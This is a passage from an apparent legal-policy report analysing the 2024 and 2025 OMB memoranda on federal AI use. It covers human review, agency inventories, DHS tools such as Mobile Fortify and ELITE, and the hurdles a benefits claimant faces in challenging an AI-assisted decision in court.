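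Stanford RegLab also objected that any tool that qualified as rights-impacting triggered every procedure. It cited *Mathews v. Eldridge* for the principle that procedure should match the risk. OMB declined to adopt risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act and called its approach more streamlined. It relied on the phrase "where practicable" to give agencies some of the flexibility that tiers would have provided, but the phrase leaves applicants unsure what to expect.

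The group's most important criticism was that individual notices and appeals are poor at correcting errors that affect many people. Ruth may persuade a reviewer that she and her sister are honest, but the model will still add 1.3 to the score of anyone else with a shared address. OMB's annual retesting might catch the problem, but OMB did not require agencies to compare the tool with a sample of cases decided without AI, a check that Ho and Engstrom had proposed in 2020 and the letter recommended again.

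### Gaps in coverage

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023) had nearly the opposite worry. It welcomed the opt-outs and human review but expected agencies to miss risky uses or exempt themselves from the rules. NASA's inspector general had found that staff used their own definitions of AI when reporting it. CDT wanted agencies to disclose in their inventories which tools they had classified as rights-impacting, and OMB required this from 2024.

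The two groups also disagreed about how officials would behave. RegLab thought a cautious Chief AI Officer would rarely exempt a harmless tool, because granting an exemption invites scrutiny. CDT thought generous waivers would tempt agencies to skip the safeguards, and asked for a strong presumption against them. OMB responded with the annual certification and the public summaries but did not change the grounds for a waiver. Publicity would discourage the abuse CDT feared, but if RegLab was right, it would also make officers even more cautious about granting exemptions.

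CDT also asked for additions to the list of presumed uses, including clearer coverage of immigration enforcement, where officials had run facial recognition on the driver's licence photographs of about a third of American adults. The final list added forecasts of people's migration and broadened the law enforcement entry from iris and facial matching to biometric identification in general. OMB did not add the mention of union membership and workplace organising that CDT requested, although the list covered workplace surveillance in general. Other commenters wanted outright bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB did not ban any uses, reasoning that agencies already had to stop using AI whose risks they could not manage.

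The largest gap concerned AI bought with federal grants. Local housing authorities had used emergency safety grants from the Department of Housing and Urban Development to buy surveillance cameras, some with facial recognition, and had used the cameras to catch and evict tenants who broke their leases. CDT wanted Chief AI Officers to oversee grants that pay for AI. In the final memorandum, OMB only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting grant criteria. OMB also added the monitoring of public housing tenants to the presumed uses, but the memorandum covered only AI used by federal agencies or on their behalf. A local authority that bought its own cameras with a federal grant generally had no duty under the memorandum to warn a tenant or have a person review the footage before seeking an eviction.

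## What the 2025 OMB memorandum kept and removed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, but the 2024 memorandum stayed in effect for another ten weeks. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation cancelled President Biden's order without addressing what agencies had done under it. OMB had also written the memorandum to satisfy the 2020 and 2022 statutes, so agencies still had to follow its minimum practices, which had taken effect only seven weeks before the revocation.

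On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave OMB 60 days to revise the memorandum. OMB issued the revision after 70 days. It could hardly have dropped the memorandum without replacing it, because Congress had twice told it to write one.

The replacement memorandum of April 3, 2025 appears to still be in force in December 2026. The latest confirmation is OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), issued in August, which tells agencies to follow the memorandum if the two conflict. OMB has issued other memoranda on AI, but they concern purchasing. One from April 2025 requires contracts for high-impact AI to comply with the minimum practices, according to Friedler and Selbst. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*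 (2025), issued that December, covers contracts for large language models and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It requires that agency staff have a way to report outputs that violate the principles, but this does not help an applicant like Ruth Keller get a person to look at her case.

### The human provisions compared

The 2025 memorandum replaced the separate rights and safety categories with a single high-impact category. OMB kept most of the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, including deciding eligibility for benefits, detecting fraud and assigning penalties, but removed elections and a range of uses in education.

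| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping non-compliant use | Required | Required |
| Training for operators | Periodic, specific to the tool, and covering automation bias | Periodic and specific to the tool |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions the AI may not take without more oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Fail-safe | Required where immediate human intervention is not practicable | When practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices |
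| Human reconsideration | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | "When appropriate", for all high-impact AI |
| Notice that a service uses AI | Required for people it is likely to affect | Not required |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required if the use of AI resulted in it | Not required |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, except for fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Human review of the system | At least once a year, with new testing | Periodic, where feasible |
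| Waivers | Certified yearly, with public summaries | The same |

The 2025 memorandum requires agencies to offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a prompt human review and "a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". The comma suggests that the condition applies to the review as well as the appeal. The 2024 condition, "where practicable", depended on what an agency could manage, while the new one depends on what the agency considers suitable. An agency with plenty of reviewers would have had trouble refusing a review under the old wording, but it could now refuse more easily by deciding that this kind of case does not call for one. As before, an agency may use an existing appeal process, and the process should avoid unnecessary burdens on the person.

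The oversight provision is arguably stronger than before, because every high-impact use must now have suitable human oversight. An agency can no longer conclude that none of its decisions needs a human. But OMB did not explain what makes oversight suitable, so an agency could still defend an automatic freeze on Ruth's claim if officials monitored the system as a whole.

The 2025 memorandum no longer mentions automation bias, although it still requires operators to learn to interpret the tool's output and manage its risks. Friedler and Selbst observe that the words "bias" and "equity" have both disappeared from the memorandum. That may fully explain the omission, because an editor removing references to bias in the sense of discrimination could easily have removed automation bias too, even though it has nothing to do with discrimination.

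The end of mandatory yearly reviews could matter more to Ruth than any of these changes. OMB's 2024 memorandum required agencies to review and retest each year, but an agency now sets its own schedule for reassessment. The agency could reasonably choose a three-year interval. If the fraud model treats a shared address as suspicious, that error could then remain until the next reassessment unless the agency's monitoring found it sooner.

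OMB did add one requirement for human involvement, which is that an official must sign each impact assessment to accept the risk, after seeing comments from a reviewer who had no part in developing the tool. OMB wants agencies to assign this to officials "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably those accountable for the program's results. A named signatory would make it harder for an agency to claim later that nobody knew what its software was doing. But the official accepts the risk of using the tool on everyone, and doesn't have to review individual files such as Ruth's.

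The assessment is also less demanding. OMB dropped the requirement that benefits meaningfully outweigh risks, though an agency must still stop using the AI if it cannot properly mitigate the risks. OMB also replaced the duty to consult affected communities with an option for users and the public to submit feedback "where appropriate".

### A year to comply, and an exemption for pilots

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put the new practices in place and document them. Because OMB rescinded the old memorandum immediately, an agency could stop sending notices in April 2025 and wait up to a year before it had to offer the new form of human review. Agencies still had to follow statutes and due process during that time, but some tools may have been subject to no minimum practices for a year.

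Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB has not set a maximum size or length for a pilot. In 2024, it had excused controlled testing but generally not the use of AI under real-world conditions.

When possible, agencies must let people who may interact with the AI in a pilot opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. Suppose Ruth's agency tries the fraud score on 2,000 claims in one state for four months. It should give her notice and a way to decline, if it can. She loses the notice and the option to decline when the agency extends the score to the whole country.

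Requiring an opt-out for pilots but not for tested tools makes more sense if consent is a substitute for testing than if the opt-out is meant to protect people from powerful systems. A pilot may skip some of the safeguards, so people can refuse to take part. Once the agency has tested the tool and an official has accepted the risk, OMB regards those steps as sufficient protection and no longer requires an opt-out.

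### The same tool, classified two ways

Under the 2025 memorandum, a use of AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action". An agency therefore cannot avoid the minimum practices just by putting an examiner's name on the decision letter. But AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for the decision, and according to a footnote, a tool can be part of the process in a listed category without meeting that test. Human involvement can therefore take a tool out of the high-impact category only if it changes what the decision is based on.

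Suppose Ruth's agency buys software that summarizes medical records in one page and suggests a result. Examiners in Tulsa read the whole file, cite the scans and the surgeon's letter in their reasons, and reject the suggestion when the evidence contradicts it. Examiners in Fresno have sixty files a day and paste the summary into the decision. Both offices follow a manual with the instruction, "The examiner reviews the file and decides."

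OPM's advice concerns hiring, but it interprets the same definition. OPM describes the inquiry as "functional, not formal". Under its approach, the output would generally not be a principal basis in Tulsa, where the official's own review of the record justifies the result, but it would be one in Fresno, where officials ratify the output without independently reviewing the record. OPM also treats the output as a principal basis when an official's recorded reasons for an adverse recommendation merely restate the software's. It considers a score likely to be a principal basis if nobody can trace it to the adopted criteria and the applicant's own answers.

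These distinctions are sensible, and they make OPM's position stricter than its headline conclusion that most common hiring uses are not high-impact. The difficulty is that an agency normally classifies a tool before using it, based on how it expects staff to work, and nearly every agency will expect them to work as they do in Tulsa. OPM's model form has a space to describe the workflow and two boxes, "high-impact" and "not high-impact". An agency that ticks the second box no longer has to do the monitoring that might have shown that its examiners work as they do in Fresno.

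OPM anticipated part of this problem, but its advice covers only hiring. OPM wants agencies to check the accuracy of screening tools by sampling, and to revisit the classification if audits show that the human review is not working as documented. It consulted OMB but describes the assessments as its own views, not official OMB determinations.

OMB also made it easier to take a listed use out of the high-impact category. In 2024 only the Chief AI Officer could do so, after a documented risk assessment, and had to certify every year that the decision was still valid. Now an "appropriate agency official" makes the decision and notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing. The officer may overrule it at any time, but only waivers now need yearly certification. The memorandum is inconsistent about when agencies must report these determinations to OMB. The main text requires agencies to provide them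 on request, while the table of deadlines at the end lists them among the things agencies must report every year. The agency must still publish a summary where the law allows.

The presumption that listed uses are high-impact is now nearly circular. The 2024 list applied if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. The 2025 list applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is what the presumption is supposed to settle. An agency could argue that its tool is not a principal basis, so the presumption never arose and it has nothing to document. OPM takes the better view that a tool used for a listed purpose is high-impact until documented facts show otherwise.

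Alder reports that Quinn Anex-Ries considered OPM's advice a positive step overall because it gives agencies clear instructions. His main worry was software that assesses and recommends individual candidates. He and OPM agree that labeling a use high-impact does not prohibit it. They disagree about whether testing and monitoring are worth the effort when an official is supposed to read the file anyway.

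### How much changed

Friedler and Selbst emphasise that, besides the duty to stop non-compliant use, OMB kept the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers and the public inventories. They attribute this continuity partly to Trump's own 2020 order on government AI, which neither president rescinded, and to the statutes that built on it. Some of the same officials had also worked on AI policy in earlier administrations. The text shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, so it is often hard to tell whether OMB deleted a sentence to change policy or to save space.

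They do not think this explains the loss of notice and the opt-out. They see that loss as a shift from individual redress to risk management, in which an agency concentrates on making the system acceptable overall. The pilot exemption fits that reading well. The right of appeal fits it less well, because OMB could easily have cut it too but kept redress, in a more limited form, as one of the minimum practices.

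They also consider the narrower treatment of discrimination a major change. The 2024 memorandum covered harmful bias and unequal results even if they were lawful, while the 2025 memorandum refers to violations of civil rights law. A separate 2025 executive order rejected disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group more than others. An examiner looking at Ruth's claim alone cannot see a pattern across 50,000 claims, so appeals are a poor substitute for the tests that OMB cut back.

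Civil liberties groups care more about what individuals lost. In March 2025 a coalition letter published by the ACLU (2025) asked OMB to keep the public inventories in plain language and the notice to "negatively affected individuals". The privacy group EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* had listed the opt-out in favor of a human decision-maker among the improvements in the 2024 text. The groups have a stronger case on notice than on the opt-out, which was in force for four months at most and had several exceptions.

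The administration thought the earlier duties were too heavy. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The criticism had some merit, as the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also found that agencies and vendors could struggle to reconcile AI guidance with older purchasing rules, particularly over when to assess a product's risks.

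OMB kept the expensive requirements, which are testing, impact assessments and monitoring. A sentence about AI in a denial letter costs little by comparison, although it may prompt more questions and appeals. In August 2026, OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* put the average time to fill a federal job at 87 days, against a target of 80, and found that agencies were still interpreting the high-impact standard too strictly. Removing individual notice had evidently not fixed that, since the standard determines whether an agency must test its software.

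### Appealing without knowing about the software

*OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the 2024 memorandum, describes notice and review as consecutive steps. The agency tells a person about an adverse decision that resulted from AI, then provides human review if the person contests it. The 2025 memorandum removed the notice step and kept human review.

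For an ordinary denial, the second step can work on its own. Section 555 of the APA requires that Ruth get a letter, and her program offers reconsideration whether or not software was involved. If the new reviewer reads the whole file and finds that the surgeon's letter outweighs the other evidence, it doesn't matter that Ruth never knew about the summary tool.

A claimant is worse off if the reviewer relies on the software output behind the original decision. If her letter says only that her circumstances suggest a fraudulent claim, she might send twenty pages of irrelevant medical records, and the reviewer might see the same score of 83 and agree with it. If she knew that the software had counted her shared address against her, she would explain that the other claimant there is her sister. Telling her only that "AI assisted in this decision" would not help much. She needs to know which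 facts counted against her, and due process or her program's rules may entitle her to that information even though OMB no longer requires notice.

The loss is greatest when the agency sends the claimant no letter. If the agency moves her claim to the back of the queue or holds it for a fraud check because of a high score, she may assume that the agency is just slow. She has no decision to appeal and no reason to ask for a person to review her claim. The public inventory might list the tool, but she would have to guess that it explained her delay. The 2024 duty to warn people that a service used AI was meant for this situation, but the 2025 memorandum removed that duty too. An agency may still give such warnings voluntarily, since OMB encourages agencies to develop their own practices.

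## How agencies comply and who checks them

Ruth Keller cannot enforce the 2025 memorandum in court, so her protection under it depends on officials checking one another, and most of those officials work for the agency whose software they review.

A program office might decide that its fraud score is not high-impact because an investigator looks at every flagged claim. If the agency's Chief AI Officer lets that decision stand, none of the minimum practices apply to the score. Later checks mostly apply to uses the agency has already classified as high-impact, so they are unlikely to catch a mistake in that decision.

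| Step | Who acts | Who can object | If nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the use | An agency official | The Chief AI Officer, at any time | A use classed as not high-impact escapes the minimum practices |
| Accepting the risk | An accountable official | An independent reviewer, who comments first | The agency starts using the AI |
| Waiving a practice | The Chief AI Officer | OMB, which gets a report within 30 days | The waiver continues if the officer recertifies it each year |
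| Stopping a non-compliant use | The agency | OMB, in periodic reviews or on request | The use may simply continue |
| Publishing the inventory | The agency | OMB, auditors, Congress and the public | The entry stands, perhaps until the next year |

OMB made the Chief AI Officer responsible for both promoting the use of AI and overseeing compliance, two duties that can conflict. Large agencies must also have an AI governance board, chaired by an official at the deputy secretary level, with members from offices such as privacy and civil rights. Those members can object, but the memorandum does not give them a veto. The officer can grant waivers without OMB's approval, and OMB learns of them afterward.

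Some agencies have not set up even these internal checks. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency still needed to set up a governance board and classify high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had not identified any high-impact uses that spring.

Agencies also had to publish compliance plans by September 30, 2025. FedScoop, a government technology news site, located roughly 20 of them and found that agencies' progress on high-impact uses varied widely. The National Law Review reported that the National Archives planned to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

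### What the inventories count

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned AI uses in their first inventories, but that 15 of them had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

Reports of growth since then vary because the 2024 total changed. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) compares 1,757 uses in 2024 with 3,611 in the inventory that OMB published in April 2026, an increase of 105 percent. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives a later count of 2,133 for 2024, which reduces the increase to about 70 percent. Better reporting accounts for some of the growth. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects. Without NASA, the 70 percent increase falls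 to about 50 percent.

According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies classed 12 percent of their AI uses, or roughly 430, as high-impact in 2025. In 2024 they had classed about 16 percent, or roughly 340, as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Agencies also put 110 uses in a new category for those presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Counting those 110 as high-impact would raise the 2025 share to about 15 percent. The comparison is rough because agencies could also exclude listed uses in 2024, but it suggests that these determinations explain much of the fall in the share.

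Many agencies justified the exclusions by saying the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called that test "extremely narrow". Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be easier to apply, but it could cover a scanner or a search tool, which would bring back the problem Stanford RegLab raised.

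The Department of Health and Human Services reported more uses of AI than any other agency but classed very few as high-impact. Its list includes two tools that help find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on DEI. Justin Fox had used ChatGPT for much the same task at the National Endowment for the Humanities.

Nobody can reliably count how many of the 3,611 uses have human oversight, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has no field specifically for it. The closest questions cover operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process. Agencies must answer them only for fully deployed high-impact uses, mostly by choosing from a list. An agency could therefore lose the staff who oversee its AI without having to change its entry. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human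 in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

OMB also lets agencies report twenty common uses of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents and summarising long reports. If Ruth's examiner pastes her medical file into the office chatbot, and the agency does not consider this high-impact, the public may learn only that the agency uses AI to summarise reports. An agency also cannot list a use that its leaders do not know about, as happened at the humanities endowment.

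### Two deadlines

The first deadline for the minimum practices was December 1, 2024. That month the Department of Homeland Security announced that it had reviewed all its AI uses again. DHS (2024) listed 158 active uses and identified 39 as affecting safety or rights. An analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, concluded that the department seemed to treat human review of the output as enough to exclude many other tools from that category. The department also often omitted answers about harmful effects and appeals, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

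Unlike its predecessor, the 2025 memorandum had no procedure for extensions. An agency that was not ready by April 3, 2026 could keep using a tool only if it waived the missing practices, ran the tool as a limited pilot or determined that the tool was not high-impact.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done soon after the deadline. Some of the results were:

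| Agency | What it did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | It did not name those uses |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses | It had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses | Its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review |
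| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Its other two high-impact entries had no information about appeals |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | The practices no longer applied to them |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |

Reclassifying a general office assistant may well be correct. The NASA and EPA entries are harder to defend. Unless an exemption applied, both agencies should have finished the work by the deadline or stopped using the tools. OMB does not appear to have publicly ordered either agency to stop.

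Agencies made little use of waivers. FedScoop found one in use at the Department of Energy, covering the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. An agency that wants less work has more reason to reclassify a tool as not high-impact than to seek a waiver, because reclassifying removes all the minimum practices, while a waiver removes only those it names and must be certified every year.

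The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop published its findings. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings rejected that as an excuse because the department had known about the deadline for a year.

### Homeland Security's July update

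The department posted its updated AI inventory in July. The inventory listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and the department filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department also made changes that it did not explain.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not" and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. It gave no reason in the inventory, although the memorandum generally requires a public justification. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set", because the agency had done the work and then removed the evidence.

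ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to pilot status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". The change could be genuine if ICE scaled back the program, but relabelling the tool would not by itself meet the conditions for the pilot exemption.

The July update also corrected the entry for a translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews. In January, ICE had listed the tool as not yet deployed. The update gave a start date of June 2025, so for about a year, a person whose answers the tool mistranslated could not have learned from the public inventory that it was in use.

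The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, raised the classification of a screening tool to high-impact. It described the tool's safeguards but marked an appeal process "not applicable". Bowman objected that an error could leave someone detained or unable to travel.

### A face scan in the street

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets ICE agents photograph a person's face, take contactless fingerprints or scan an identity document. CBP's systems compare the results with records in government databases and return possible matches. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images and that agents had used them while detaining protesters and suspected undocumented immigrants.

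ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025. DHS's January 2026 *AI Use Case Inventory* listed it as deployed and high-impact, but ICE still described the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review, operator training, fail-safe and appeal process as "in-progress". This did not yet breach the memorandum, because agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

ICE was still using the app when the deadline passed. An update dated June 12, which appears to be the one the department posted in July, reported that ICE had sufficient monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights. But it included no monitoring results or performance rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The public record does not show whether ICE finished the safeguards by April 3. If it did, the department was merely late in reporting them.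 If it did not, and no waiver applied, ICE should have stopped using the app.

Responsibility for testing is also divided. According to ICE's entry, CBP owns the matching models, and ICE did not train, test or evaluate them. CBP's tests might be enough for the models themselves, but the memorandum calls for testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes. For this app, that would include testing how agents respond to a poor match from a photo taken on a dark street. An agency without access to a model can still test it by submitting sample queries and checking the results.

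The inventory describes a tool that helps agents confirm identities. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025) accused ICE of treating a match as a "definitive determination of immigration status". The letter also quoted a department policy that bars using facial recognition identification as the sole basis for enforcement. EPIC campaigns against this kind of surveillance, so its letter is not neutral evidence, but the accusation concerns the most important part of the agent's role, because agents who must accept a match have little left to judge.

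On paper, the agent decides whether to detain someone. The person can offer other proof of identity, but it helps during the encounter only if the agent is willing to consider it. If ICE tries to deport the person in immigration court, a judge decides the case and the government must prove that the person is not a citizen. A citizen whom agents hold for three hours and then release gets no such hearing and would have to complain to the department or sue.

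*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE also plans to offer a facial recognition app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Local police officers would use a federal match to check someone's immigration status. Training them to interpret the result would be much harder than training ICE's own agents.

### Choosing where to look

ICE uses another tool, ELITE, developed by the data analysis company Palantir, to find people it may want to deport. Homeland Security presumed that ELITE was high-impact but determined that it was not. The department says that the tool extracts addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records, and that officers check these leads before deciding what to do.

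Other evidence suggests a larger role. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites internal ICE material, first reported by 404 Media, showing that ELITE can map potential targets, compile a dossier on each person and assign a confidence score to each person's current address. It also cites reporting and officers' sworn testimony that ICE uses the tool to find "target rich" areas.

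The two accounts can both be true because they concern different decisions. An officer looking for one man can check whether he still lives in apartment 12. But ICE might also send a team to an apartment complex because the map shows forty possible targets there, and the agents might question a neighbour who was never on the map. An officer could have checked all forty addresses without reviewing a lead about the neighbour. The department's argument for the lower classification is fairly strong for the first use but much weaker for the second, where the map may be the main reason the agents are there.

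Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues more broadly that the department avoids the high-impact label by pointing to human review, even though review does not remove the AI's influence on the reviewer. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that seeks records about the department's surveillance. The memorandum partly supports this argument, since it provides that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight. The officers' testimony is stronger evidence about ELITE because it concerns how they used the tool.

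Officers make the final decisions about stops and arrests. The neighbour could challenge what the agents did, but would probably not know that ELITE had helped send them there. The memorandum also gives the neighbour no way to contest the classification.

### A health score for veterans

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has more high-impact uses than all the other agencies combined. One of its older models, the Care Assessment Needs score, estimates a patient's risk of hospital admission or death so that staff can identify patients who may need more support. It is one of the simple regressions that Friedler and Selbst cite, like Ruth's fraud score in type.

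Clinicians decide what care to offer, and a veteran who disagrees can ask for a clinical appeal, usually with help from a patient advocate. An appeal works if a doctor refuses a treatment the veteran asked for, but it does much less for someone whose score is too low to prompt a call from a nurse, because that veteran doesn't know there was a decision to appeal.

Friedler was disappointed that the department's 2025 inventory gave less detail than the previous one about how it managed risks and protected veterans. She accepted that staff might still be taking the same care, but she was less confident that they were. The department completed its compliance fields in April, though a veteran could not tell from a "yes" to a question about appeals whether the process covers people who never received a call.

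### What outside scrutiny has changed

Audits have improved the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI uses. GAO told the department to complete the inventory in 2023, found remaining gaps in 2024, and found in February 2026 that the latest version contained the required information. That finding did not cover whether the tools were accurate or whether the department used them as described. The department's inspector general had separately found 66 uses that the department listed internally but left out of its public inventory without formal justification.

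Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the current administration's minimal transparency standards. The public can learn very little from an inventory even when every required field is filled in, especially if "in-progress" is an acceptable answer.

Journalists have been better at finding out how agencies use the tools. 404 Media reported on Mobile Fortify before the department listed it, and its reporting on ELITE revealed functions that the department's description leaves out. It is hard to prove that either report caused a change, because the department had to publish an inventory anyway. But without the reports, readers would have had little reason to question the official descriptions.

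Freedom of information requests have produced useful records, but often after the agency had already committed to a course of action. Democracy Forward obtained documents showing that Homeland Security had worked on a surveillance system with the contractor CACI since at least 2020. Wilkinson reported that in September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people. Homeland Security's own directive prohibits improper large-scale monitoring, but ICE's information office will assess whether the contractor's use of AI complies, and the Chief AI Officer can waive the prohibition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's lawsuit over Medicare's prior authorization pilot also produced letters about delays, but it did not end the program.

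Congress's most lasting contribution is the law that requires the inventories, so a new administration could not simply abolish them. Its members have had less success with individual tools. Representatives Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson held a "shadow hearing" on ICE's technology in July 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026). Such an unofficial hearing can publicise testimony but cannot compel officials to attend or hand over documents.

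No agency appears to have publicly named a tool that it stopped using for failing the minimum practices. The Department of Labor came closest, with a general statement about uses it had "paused or discontinued". In 2026, ICE retired its Hurricane Score, which it had used for seven years to rate from one to five how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. ICE had classed the score as high-impact but published no finding that it failed to comply. Wirtschafter guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. The deadline may also have prompted ICE to drop a tool that was not worth testing, in which case the rule worked without being enforced.

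## Taking an AI-assisted decision to court

Even if nobody inside the government objects to the software an agency used on Ruth Keller's claim, she can still sue. The APA lets a person harmed by agency action ask a federal court to review it. Before a judge considers whether the agency treated her properly, though, she has to meet several requirements that have little to do with that question.

### Finding out in time

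Ruth can challenge a denial without knowing about the software, but she will probably dispute the examiner's stated reasons and miss the score behind them. The 2025 memorandum does not require the agency to tell her about the score, so she has to ask. The Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents request many of the records an agency keeps under their names, and the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents about the tool. Agencies may withhold trade secrets, internal deliberations and some law enforcement techniques, which could cover much of a fraud model. The law on such requests may change. Howe and Dallas (2026) report in *Court grants cases on DOGE data dispute, prisoners' rights* that the Supreme Court has taken a case about the orders trial judges may make when someone sues for government records.

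Suing does not guarantee disclosure either, because the agency assembles the record. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon let the grantees gather evidence, but courts seldom allow this without some sign that the record is incomplete. A claimant who does not know about the tool may have no such sign to offer.

The deadline to sue can pass before a person learns how the agency reached its decision. Social Security claimants have 60 days to sue after the agency's final decision. *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986) may help those who miss the deadline. The Social Security Administration had used an unpublished internal policy to deny benefits to people with severe mental illness, presuming that many of them could do unskilled work. The Supreme Court let people who had missed the deadline join the case because they could not have known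 about the policy. A secret scoring threshold is a close parallel, though an agency would answer that it listed the tool in its public inventory.

### Agency appeals come first

Under *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), a person must use an agency's internal appeals before suing under the APA only if a statute or the agency's rules require it. Many benefit statutes do, so Ruth should normally ask for reconsideration and a hearing before she sues. In *City of New York*, the Court excused claimants who had not finished their appeals, partly because they were challenging a hidden policy that applied to everyone and not just the results in their own cases.

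Ruth should also object to the software during those appeals if she knows about it. In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), the Supreme Court let Social Security claimants raise a constitutional objection for the first time in court, partly because the agency's judges had no power to fix the problem. Ruth could make the same argument about an examiner who cannot change the model, but she would be safer not relying on it.

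### Harm, finality and discretion

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A denied allowance clearly qualifies, but a bad score may not. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to third parties could sue for damages over the false alerts. By the same reasoning, Ruth probably could not sue over a fraud score of 83 that stayed in a file and affected nothing.

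A past injury does not always entitle a person to an injunction against future conduct. In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not get an injunction against chokeholds because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. A citizen whom agents detained after a mistaken face scan would have the same difficulty.

Section 704 of the APA generally limits review to "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the action must complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. Ruth's denial qualifies once any required appeals are over, but a referral to investigators does not. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), even a formal complaint accusing oil companies of unfair competition was not final, because it only began the proceedings. Ruth also cannot challenge the agency's "use of AI" in general, because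 *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990) requires a challenge to a particular action, which could be the cutoff that rejects her claim.

If the score only puts her claim on hold, she has no final decision to challenge. She can instead ask a judge under section 706(1) to compel action that the agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Judges are often patient with agencies that have long backlogs, and when they do order action, they usually tell the agency to decide the claim without requiring it to approve the claim.

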